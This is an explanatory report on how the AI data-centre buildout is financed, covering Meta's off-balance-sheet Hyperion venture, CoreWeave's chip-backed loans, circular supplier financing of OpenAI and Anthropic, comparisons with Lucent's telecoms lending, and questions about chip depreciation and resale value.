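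Meta's accounts do not list the future rent or the guarantee as a liability. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites Meta's explanation that it has recorded nothing for the guarantee because payments are "not probable". Meta also leaves out the venture's $27 billion of debt because it concluded that it does not have the power to direct the venture. That judgment is debatable, because Meta is developing the campus, will be its only occupant and has provided the guarantee. Meta's auditor listed the judgment as a critical audit matter, the label for the hardest judgments in an audit.

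Van Nieuwerburgh calls this treatment a form of regulatory arbitrage, arguing that Meta is certain to face a liability, either rent if it renews or the guarantee if it leaves. That is slightly overstated, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. But the campus would probably sell for that much only if demand for computing were strong, and then Meta would have less reason to leave.

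Keeping the debt off its accounts costs Meta money. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself, and they paid 6.58% interest. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate at least one percentage point lower, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. The venture passes the extra interest on to Meta through the rent. The bonds then rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar, so investors would evidently have accepted a lower rate. Pimco, which had bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, made about $2 billion.

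In return for the extra interest, Meta can leave a campus it no longer needs and avoids looking like a company that owns a lot of heavy infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the second benefit is worth far more than the interest, because investors pay much more for each dollar of a software company's profit than for a dollar of an infrastructure company's. If that is right, the benefit depends on shareholders giving less weight to a promise in a footnote than to a debt on the balance sheet. Credit analysts are harder to mislead, and Moody's has added up the hyperscalers' unrecorded leases itself.

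### What a guarantee can cost

Suppose a tenant has guaranteed that a campus will be worth $20 billion. The project owes its lenders $18 billion, and the owners' stake is worth the other $2 billion. The tenant leaves and the campus sells for $12 billion. The tenant then owes

guaranteed value − sale price = $20 billion − $12 billion = $8 billion

The sale price and the guarantee payment give the project $20 billion, enough to repay the lenders in full and return the owners' $2 billion, so the tenant bears the whole loss. If the guarantee were capped at $5 billion, the project would have only $17 billion. The owners would lose everything and the lenders would lose $1 billion. If the tenant were bankrupt and paid nothing, the lenders would lose $6 billion, a third of what they lent.

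The guarantee also makes the tenant less likely to leave. If leaving would save the tenant $8 billion in rent over the next four years but require it to pay $8 billion at once under the guarantee, it gains nothing over those four years by leaving. A short lease with a large guarantee can therefore work much like a long lease, which is why lenders accept it.

A guarantee is most expensive when the tenant most wants to leave, because a replacement is likely to be hard to find then. A hyperscaler gives up a campus when it has more computing power than it can use, and its competitors probably have too much as well. Few other companies could fill a 2 GW site even in a good year.

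### Why a loan secured on chips can be cheaper

CoreWeave, the neocloud, takes out separate loans backed by individual customers' contracts. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion secured by chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave had told investors that its next such loan would cover more than 90% of the project's capital expenditure and yield 7–7.5%. That yield is unusual for CoreWeave, based on three interest rates collected by Cape Fear Advisors.

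| Borrowing | Yield |
|---|---|
| Meta's five-year bonds | 5.85% |
| CoreWeave's planned loan, secured on chips and a Meta contract | 7–7.5% |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 | 17.9% |

Lenders to the project rely mainly on Meta's payments, and much less on CoreWeave's own credit. They have first claim on the cash from the contract, and they can take the chips if CoreWeave defaults. In CoreWeave's earlier loans, a serious breach of the customer contract triggers a "cash trap", which keeps the project's money with the lenders instead of releasing it to CoreWeave. In an $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave signed in March, reportedly also secured on Meta contracts, CoreWeave's own bankruptcy would trigger a cash trap.

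Lenders also limit how much they advance based on who the customer is. One earlier CoreWeave loan covers 90% of the value of one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75% of another, reportedly with OpenAI. CoreWeave has to find the rest, and would lose that money before the lenders lose any of theirs.

The gap in borrowing cost between the secured loan and the unsecured bonds is more than ten percentage points, or about $470 million a year on $4.5 billion. CoreWeave saves less than that overall, because each secured loan gives its lenders first claim on another good contract and leaves the unsecured bondholders only what remains. That first claim helps make the loan cheap, but it also makes the bonds riskier and so more expensive.

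Lenders depend on CoreWeave to deliver, as well as on Meta's good credit. Under the contract that CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays for the services it receives and can recover its prepayments if CoreWeave is late enough. SpaceX accepted stricter terms when it leased chips from a company managed by Apollo, and reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. The terms of CoreWeave's new loan were not yet public at the end of November, and may include a stronger promise from Meta.

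The collateral is also hard to value. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* points out that there are few reliable indices of rental prices and no active market in which lenders could protect themselves against falling prices. Most banks therefore require a customer or guarantor with an investment-grade rating.

CoreWeave's long customer contracts last four or five years, but it has rented the buildings for 12 to 15. When a contract ends, the lenders may have been repaid, but CoreWeave will still owe a decade of rent. CoreWeave reports that it is meeting the terms of its loans, and it has disclosed no cash trap or cancelled contract.

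### Why the totals differ

Estimates of AI debt range from about $300 billion to more than $4 trillion, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | Bonds that analysts expected big technology companies to sell in 2026 |
| Over $680 billion | All debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October (Federal Reserve) |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers still owe (Federal Reserve) |
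| About $970 billion | Hyperscalers' lease commitments at the end of 2025, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets (Moody's) |
| Over $3 trillion | Seven companies' unstarted leases, purchase contracts and guarantees in mid-2026 (Federal Reserve) |
| Slightly over $4 trillion | Potential exposure (Bank of England) |

The first two figures measure new borrowing over a year, and the third measures the debt outstanding at one moment. Moody's figure covers future rent. The Fed's $3 trillion covers commitments by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and excludes their ordinary debt, which Fed governor Michael Barr expected to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Together, the commitments and debt come to roughly $4 trillion, close to the Bank of England's figure, although the two central banks may not be counting the same companies or commitments.

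Most of these figures should not be added together, because the total would count the same project more than once. At Hyperion, for example, the venture owes $27 billion in bonds, Meta has a lease commitment for the rent that will repay those bonds, and a guarantee of up to $28 billion covers the same buildings.

Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Fed's $3 trillion figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. This consisted of $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, $1.14 trillion of leases that had not started and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Guarantees were about 4% of the total, and adding a $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia signed in August raises their share to about 7%. Most of the total is for things the seven companies intend to use, such as chips, electricity and buildings.

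The expected loss is much smaller than the face value of these promises. The Fed's figures count payments due far in the future at face value. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $15 billion, but discounted at 6% it is worth about $9.7 billion today. The tenant also gets the use of a building, so it loses money only if that use is worth less to it than the rent. A guarantee costs the tenant nothing unless it has to pay out. If there is a 10% chance that a tenant will have to pay the $8 billion in the earlier example, the expected cost is $800 million, although the guaranteed value is $20 billion.

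That calculation works well for one campus but less well for fifty, because a fall in demand for AI could trigger many of the guarantees together. If each guarantee had an independent 10% chance of costing its guarantor money, about five would do so at any one time, and the guarantors could plan for that. The face value is useful as an upper limit on what the companies might have to pay if demand fell. The Fed notes that the figures are "not directly comparable" with ordinary debt.

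### Does spreading the debt make it safer?

There is a good case for outside financing. Outside investors bring more money than the hyperscalers could raise alone, and no single lender has to finance the whole buildout. Insurers and pension funds have obligations that stretch over decades, so they can hold a 24-year bond to maturity. Such bonds suit buildings that last as long. Hyperscalers are also stronger tenants than the companies behind the telecoms boom of the 1990s. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that hyperscalers' cash flows limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

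The researcher Arun had worried that many data centre loans would fall due at about the same time and need refinancing. According to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now* (2026), Arun now thinks that long bonds in deals such as Hyperion have delayed this problem, but still worries about dependence on a few companies and about chips that lose value faster than their leases run out. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to financial stability moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper from January 2026, but borrowing has risen a good deal since then.

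BIS later described the joint ventures and leases as "shadow borrowing", because they give the hyperscaler debt-like obligations that mostly stay off its balance sheet. Its main concern is the new financial links these arrangements create. Banks provide credit lines to the special-purpose vehicles, so trouble at a vehicle can hurt a bank that never lent to the project directly. Private credit funds may stop lending just when a vehicle needs to refinance, and a guarantee can leave the hyperscaler with losses from a risk that investors thought it had passed on. Another BIS paper, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), reported in October that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of the investment.

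Van Nieuwerburgh finds that risk changes hands without disappearing. This is clearest in a downturn, when a hyperscaler that needs less computing will probably empty the data centres it rents before those it owns. Outside investors therefore own the capacity most likely to become surplus. A guarantee like Meta's protects them, but an ordinary lease protects them only until it ends.

Adding lenders also does little to diversify the risk if they all depend on the same tenants. A pension fund might invest in ten data centres in ten states and still rely on three or four companies for nearly all the rent. Share prices suggest that data centres have become less useful for spreading risk. When the American stock market rose or fell by 1%, shares in property trusts that own data centres used to move by about 0.5%, but Van Nieuwerburgh finds that in recent years they have moved by about 1%. The trusts'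 shares now move as closely with shares in companies outside AI as with shares in AI companies.

Selling loans on can also make lenders less careful. A bank that plans to sell a data centre loan within months has less reason to check whether the tenant will stay than a bank that expects to keep the loan for ten years, as American mortgage lenders showed before 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence, from one working paper by Gete and Mercader, that banks are starting to make data centre mortgages in order to sell them. However, data centre lenders have far fewer tenants to check than mortgage lenders had borrowers.

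The case for spreading the debt is strongest for long bonds on a building with a highly rated tenant and a guarantee. It is much weaker for a neocloud whose leases run 15 years but whose customer contracts run only five. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of developers' debt. Lichtenberg quotes Barr's warning that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Investors who don't know who holds the bad loans may sell good ones too.

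### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Regulators have had trouble tracing how the projects are financed. In August, Gomes (2026) argued in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that complexity and financial innovation had become the central bank's new challenge. The Fed's November report was its first to include a section on data centre debt. In June, the BIS annual report had listed poorly disclosed pledging of assets among the risks to the financial system, according to Constantin (2026) in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. If a company does not disclose which chips or contracts it has pledged, its other lenders cannot tell what would be left for them if it defaulted.

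Van Nieuwerburgh proposes that companies disclose more about their options to leave leases and about residual value guarantees, and that researchers and regulators map who is exposed to each project. Much of this information is already public for the large companies. Cape Fear Advisors could rebuild the Fed's total from seven sets of filings, but only by searching the notes of each one. A standard table with the limit, end date and triggering event of every large guarantee would take these companies little effort to produce and save investors a lot of work.

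The larger disclosure gaps are at the project companies and neoclouds. Beignet sold its bonds under a rule for large professional investors, so it does not have to file annual financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. CoreWeave files its loan agreements but blacks out some customers' names, which it has a commercial reason to do. Regulators could collect the details confidentially and publish only totals. These would show how much debt depends on Meta or OpenAI, though an investor in one project would still need to see that project's contract.

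A stricter proposal would change the accounts themselves. American accounting rules require a tenant to record a residual value guarantee only when the tenant will probably have to pay. A 30% chance of paying $8 billion has an expected cost of $2.4 billion, but the tenant can record nothing. Recording the full guaranteed value would be just as misleading, because it would overstate the liability. Recording the expected cost would be more accurate, but the tenant would have to estimate what a half-empty campus might sell for in 2033, and it would have an incentive to estimate high because that would lower the liability it records.

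Existing accounting rules can give very different results for similar deals. SpaceX reports its chip leases with the investment firm Valor as $12.9 billion of debt because they did not pass the accounting test for a sale. Meta's Louisiana venture owes more than twice as much, and none of that debt is on Meta's balance sheet.

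## Contracts that tie chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs together

Meta can pay its rent from advertising revenue, but many other AI contracts depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, which get part of their money from their suppliers. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier or its partners.

### How the money comes back

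Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $7 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue and the chipmaker records $7 billion, for a total of $17 billion, though no outside customer has yet paid for any AI.

Adding up revenue in this way overstates sales in any supply chain, because the price of the cloud service already includes the chips. This case is unusual because the lab's money came from the chipmaker. The chipmaker paid out $10 billion, received $7 billion back and now owns shares in the lab. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, it also reports a $5 billion profit on them.

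If the lab later sells its services for more than they cost, the chipmaker has made an ordinary investment in a good customer. If the lab fails, the shares are worthless and the chipmaker has spent $12 billion and collected $7 billion. The chipmaker's first-year sales are the same in both cases, so investors have to look at who pays the lab.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that amount is due before the end of 2030.

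Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered.

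Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much easier to cancel. They are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December to June, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

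About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions, such as a partner raising the money to build, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The headline total, however, excludes a further $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. The total could therefore turn out to be much too high or much too low.

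Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic. In spring 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity. Google has promised up to $20 billion more, available on request until the end of 2030, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

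Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. They were supposed to turn into shares, but that would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership limit. Amazon, which both buys from and sells to Anthropic, can choose to collect the debt by subtracting it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

The chipmaker Broadcom goes further: it leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers to lend it the rent through a dedicated credit line. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Broadcom's potential financing at $42 billion, more than Google's and Amazon's combined.

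These suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic, but they can influence it without a vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. The prospectus warns that these partners also compete with Anthropic and could put their own computing needs first.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

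Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and had provided $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. When the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their announcements included no terms for leaving early.

OpenAI is now one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than the Xbox business. OpenAI depends even more on Microsoft, which received close to half of the $34 billion of costs in OpenAI's accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

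Microsoft also gives OpenAI time to pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about two months of revenue at the current rate, which is not unusual between businesses. The debt would be more worrying if it began to grow faster than the sales.

Oracle's link to OpenAI is simpler and probably riskier. Press reports in September 2025 put the companies' contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The exit terms are not public. Oracle has no known stake in OpenAI, so it would not share in a rise in OpenAI's value. It has the weakest credit rating of the five hyperscalers and has to build much of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it.

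### Nvidia's stakes and guarantees

Nvidia sells most of its chips to cloud companies, so when it invests in a lab, it funds a customer of its own customers. In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That capacity runs on Nvidia chips. The deal is close to the invented example above, except that Anthropic's commitment is three times Nvidia's maximum investment. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would also invest $30 billion in it.

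Nvidia's guarantees may matter more than its stakes. In September 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs to April 2032. In August 2026 it gave a $105 billion guarantee to support OpenAI's lease on a planned campus in Ohio, for which Nvidia will supply the chips. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai reports that Nvidia has also given residual value guarantees to several data centre projects.

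A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing at first and helps it sell chips. But like Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, it would probably fall due during a glut of computing, when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too. A bank or insurer would charge for the same guarantee, but it would not be losing chip sales when it had to pay out.

| Supplier and customer | Stake | Purchase commitment | Further funding or guarantee | Exit terms |
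|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% | $250 billion of additional Azure services | $13 billion promised in total, mostly paid | Not public |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Limited to 12% | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | Limited to 14.99% | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Up to $20 billion, and support for rent at some sites | Serious breach by Google |
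| Oracle and OpenAI | None known | About $300 billion over roughly five years | None known | Not public |
| Nvidia and its customers | $30 billion in OpenAI, up to $10 billion in Anthropic | Labs mostly use Nvidia chips through cloud companies | $105 billion for OpenAI's lease, and an order for CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Not public for the lease |

Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own stake in Anthropic.

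### Backlogs that depend on two labs

A company's order backlog is the work that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered. Investors treat a large backlog as evidence that spending on data centres will pay off. At several suppliers, much of the backlog comes from one or two AI labs.

| Supplier | Backlog | Share from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | OpenAI 45% |
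| Amazon Web Services | About $578 billion, September 2026 | Anthropic about 19%, OpenAI up to 24% |
| Oracle | $523 billion, November 2025 | OpenAI up to 57% |
| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion, September 2025 | OpenAI up to 40% |

Only Microsoft's percentage comes from the company itself. The others are the announced size of a contract divided by the supplier's backlog. This method overstates the share if the customer has already used some of the capacity or if the supplier does not include the whole contract in its backlog. For Amazon, the OpenAI figure includes a $38 billion contract from November 2025 and the $100 billion extension that the companies announced in February 2026. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI at the same time as the extension.

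Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows how much a single customer can move these figures. The company's commercial backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when it began to include the new OpenAI contract. The backlog reached $678 billion by June 2026 and was $677 billion in September, according to Scott (2026) in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft equals about 7% of that total.

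When an analyst asked about this dependence in early 2026, Microsoft replied that the other 55% of the backlog came from many industries and regions and had grown by 28% in a year, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have had about $344 billion of orders, not far below its entire backlog six months earlier, whereas Oracle could have lost more than half of its backlog.

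The backlogs also depend on each other. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon total almost $690 billion, and OpenAI has to pay all three from the same sales and investors. Suppose a lab expects revenue of $100 billion in 2029. It promises $20 billion a year to each of four suppliers and keeps $20 billion for other costs. If revenue reaches only $60 billion and the lab can't raise the rest, it can pay each supplier only half of what it promised.

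All four suppliers would run short at the same time because they rely on the same sales forecast. A chipmaker that sells to all four would probably see them cut their orders together, even though they are separate customers.

Anthropic's computing contracts leave it heavily dependent on its demand forecasts. As of June 2026, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and can stop with little or no notice. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. This is prudent if the forecasts are sound, but a 10th-percentile outcome is hard to estimate in an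 industry this new.

Suppliers can reduce the risk by serving both OpenAI and Anthropic. If businesses switch from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, Amazon and Microsoft may lose orders from OpenAI but gain them from Anthropic. Serving both labs doesn't help if businesses buy less AI altogether, or if competition from cheap open-weight models forces both to cut prices.

### The warning about hidden and repeated pledges

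In its annual report of June 2026, the BIS identified circular financing as a specific weakness, in which chipmakers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI labs or neoclouds that then commit to buying from them for years. Constantin quotes the BIS's warning that the terms are "typically poorly disclosed, with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

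Pledging an asset to two lenders is dangerous because both expect to recover their money from it. Suppose a neocloud borrows $800 million against chips worth $1 billion, then borrows another $500 million against the same chips from a lender who doesn't know about the first loan. If the neocloud fails and the chips sell for $700 million, the first lender gets all of it and loses $100 million, while the second loses its entire $500 million.

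American lenders normally register their claims publicly, and a careful lender checks the register, so a secret second pledge of the same chips would usually involve a serious mistake or fraud. Constantin gives no example of such a pledge. A more likely problem, though a legal one, is that several loans rely on payments from the same lab. For example, a landlord may borrow against the rent for a building while a neocloud borrows against the contract for the chips inside it. The two lenders have claims on different assets, but both need the lab to keep paying.

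Anthropic's prospectus sets out minimum payments, cancellation rights and the conditions on suppliers' money, which earlier press reports had left unclear. One report had put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, while the first version of the prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner points out that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. Lenders to projects that depend on OpenAI still have much less information.

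### The case that this is ordinary business

Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows the customer and the product better than a bank does, and can resell the product if the customer stops paying. Supplier finance can also help new competitors enter a market. Without help from Google and Nvidia, some neoclouds could not have borrowed enough to build anything.

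Shares are also safer for the financial system than loans. A lab doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling shares, so a bad year can't cause it to default on that money. If the lab fails, its shareholders lose money before its lenders do. When Amazon invests its own cash in Anthropic, Amazon's shareholders bear any loss, and they can afford a large one.

A supplier that owns part of a struggling customer loses in several ways at once. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose part of the value of its shares, some future cloud revenue and perhaps the use of chips it had installed for Anthropic. The shares could be the largest loss. Before the share sale, some investors were considering valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. At that price, a 12% stake would be worth $180 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. When such stakes rise in value, the supplier's reported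 profit also rises. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

The best argument against calling these deals circular is that most of the money now comes from outside the companies involved. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so it needed investors' money to pay its suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, its $17 billion of revenue from customers more than covered its $9.9 billion computing bill, though it still made an operating loss of $567 million.

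Broadcom, Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic up to $77 billion of further financing, less than 9% of its $900.9 billion of future commitments. Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following year. But much of that cash came from investors, including some suppliers. A small part of Anthropic's revenue may also be circular, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy its models.

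At least for Anthropic, these figures largely rebut the claim that the AI boom consists of a few companies passing the same money around. Anthropic may still have committed to buy more computing than its customers will eventually pay for. Supplier financing makes that mistake easier because it lets a lab sign larger contracts than it could with money from customers and independent investors alone.

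### The telecoms precedent

Critics often compare these deals with the loans that Lucent and Nortel, two large makers of telecoms equipment, gave their customers in the late 1990s. New telephone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, and banks would not lend them enough. The manufacturers lent them money or guaranteed their debts, and the companies used the money to buy the manufacturers' equipment.

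By September 2000 Lucent had promised or guaranteed up to $8.1 billion of customer financing, equal to about a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel had promised several billion more. Winstar, which provided wireless connections to office buildings, had an agreement to borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent. When Lucent refused to lend it more in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt. Many similar companies failed at about the same time, because they had all expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did.

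The manufacturers then lost money on the loans and lost new sales at the same time. Lucent's revenue fell from $21.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $12.3 billion the next. Nvidia's guarantees could expose it to both kinds of loss at once, and today's AI labs share a demand forecast, much as the telecoms companies did. The comparison is closest for neoclouds and small developers, which could not borrow on this scale without a supplier's support.

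The comparison with Lucent is weaker for the large labs and their main suppliers. Anthropic earns more in a quarter than most of Lucent's troubled borrowers ever earned. Amazon and Google have mainly bought shares, while Lucent mostly lent money or guaranteed debt. The suppliers are also much stronger than Lucent, which was already short of cash when its customers began to fail. Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it could write off everything OpenAI owed it at the end of September and still have a very profitable quarter.

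The present arrangements are more exposed than Lucent's in two ways. Lucent spread its loans over dozens of customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of several suppliers' orders. The sums are also larger relative to the suppliers' revenue. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio lease alone equals about half of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, twice the equivalent ratio for Lucent. Nvidia's revenue has grown since then, and the company would have to pay the full amount only if OpenAI stopped paying early in the lease and nobody else wanted the campus.

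## Whether demand and equipment life can support the debt

Nvidia and the other guarantors will have to pay if data centres earn too little to cover their rent and loans. Those earnings depend on how long the equipment stays useful and how much customers will pay to use it.

### Which parts wear out first

A campus combines computers that last a few years with buildings and power lines that last for decades. The following breakdown of one gigawatt uses Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

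| Part | Cost | Usual life |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $28 billion | Five or six years, by most companies' assumptions |
| Building, with its cooling and electrical equipment | $11 billion | 15–20 years for the equipment, 30–40 for the structure |
| Substations and other extra power equipment | $2 billion | About 40 years |

The computing equipment loses $4.7 billion of its value each year over a six-year life, which is almost nine-tenths of the total yearly loss. The building and power equipment, depreciated over 20 and 40 years, together lose $0.6 billion a year.

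Repaying debt on the buildings therefore depends on someone repeatedly buying new chips. The bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus rely on 20 years of rent, during which Meta would have to replace the computers about three times. Each replacement would cost roughly $56 billion at today's prices. The buildings may also become outdated. Racks in older data centres drew 5–10 kW, while current AI racks draw more than 100 kW and increasingly need liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that further changes of this kind could make today's sites expensive to upgrade long before their debt is due.

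### How long companies say a server lasts

A company records the cost of a server as a yearly expense called depreciation, which depends on how long it expects the server to last. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer estimate raises reported profit without changing the chip or its price.

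Hyperscalers used to assume that servers lasted three or four years, and now assume five or six (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Early in 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was speeding up technical change. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. At about the same time, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Microsoft extended the lifespans of its data centres in July 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*).

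The investor Michael Burry has called these long estimates of equipment life a common fraud. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

Cooper doesn't think the estimates are unreasonable. Companies that replace their servers on different schedules can honestly report different useful lives for them, and a company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report a loss. Cooper is more worried about American accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. Suppose a $100 installation contains $70 of equipment that lasts five years and $30 that lasts fifteen. Depreciated separately, the parts cost $14 and $2 a year,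 or $16 together. If the company instead depreciates the whole installation over an average life of eight years, the yearly cost is only $12.50, so profits look better until the company has to replace the $70 of equipment.

Lenders need to know what an old chip can earn or what it would sell for, because depreciation doesn't change the cash available to repay a loan.

### What old chips rent and sell for

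Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the best test so far. The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Many analysts had expected the rental price to collapse when Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell chips do the same work much more cheaply.

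SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from a busy market. But EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a separate index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour in October 2026. The median advertised price was $3.53, so a lender who relied on advertised prices would overestimate what the chips earn by more than a quarter.

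Resale prices are harder to interpret. Barkr, a company in the used-chip trade, publishes a price index that adjusts for chip model. It rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. The index was almost flat in the second half of 2024, but Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, describes used H100s selling for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then dropping sharply in price. So few used chips are sold that both accounts could be accurate for the sales they cover.

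All these prices come from a period of shortage. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that an old chip becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than it earns. The H100 is far from that point. With its share of the server and cooling, it draws about 1.5 kW, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a twentieth of the October rent. Owners are more likely to replace it because power is scarce. An owner who cannot get a bigger grid connection may remove a chip that still makes money because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity.

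Lenders are also cautious about how much they would recover if a borrower defaulted. Nvidia has promoted its chips as security for loans, but banks and investors value them at less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Chips are usually compared to aircraft, which lenders have long financed in a similar way, but Van Nieuwerburgh points out that chips have shorter lives and go out of date faster.

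A cluster also needs skilled people to keep it running. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan whose lenders can take over the Colossus data centre in Memphis and rent it out if xAI defaults. McNulty puts the failure rate of data centre chips at about 9% a year. At that rate, only 62% would still work after five years if nobody repaired or replaced them. Lenders who took over the site would need to keep its engineers or find others who could run it.

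### What happens to a loan when the chip loses value

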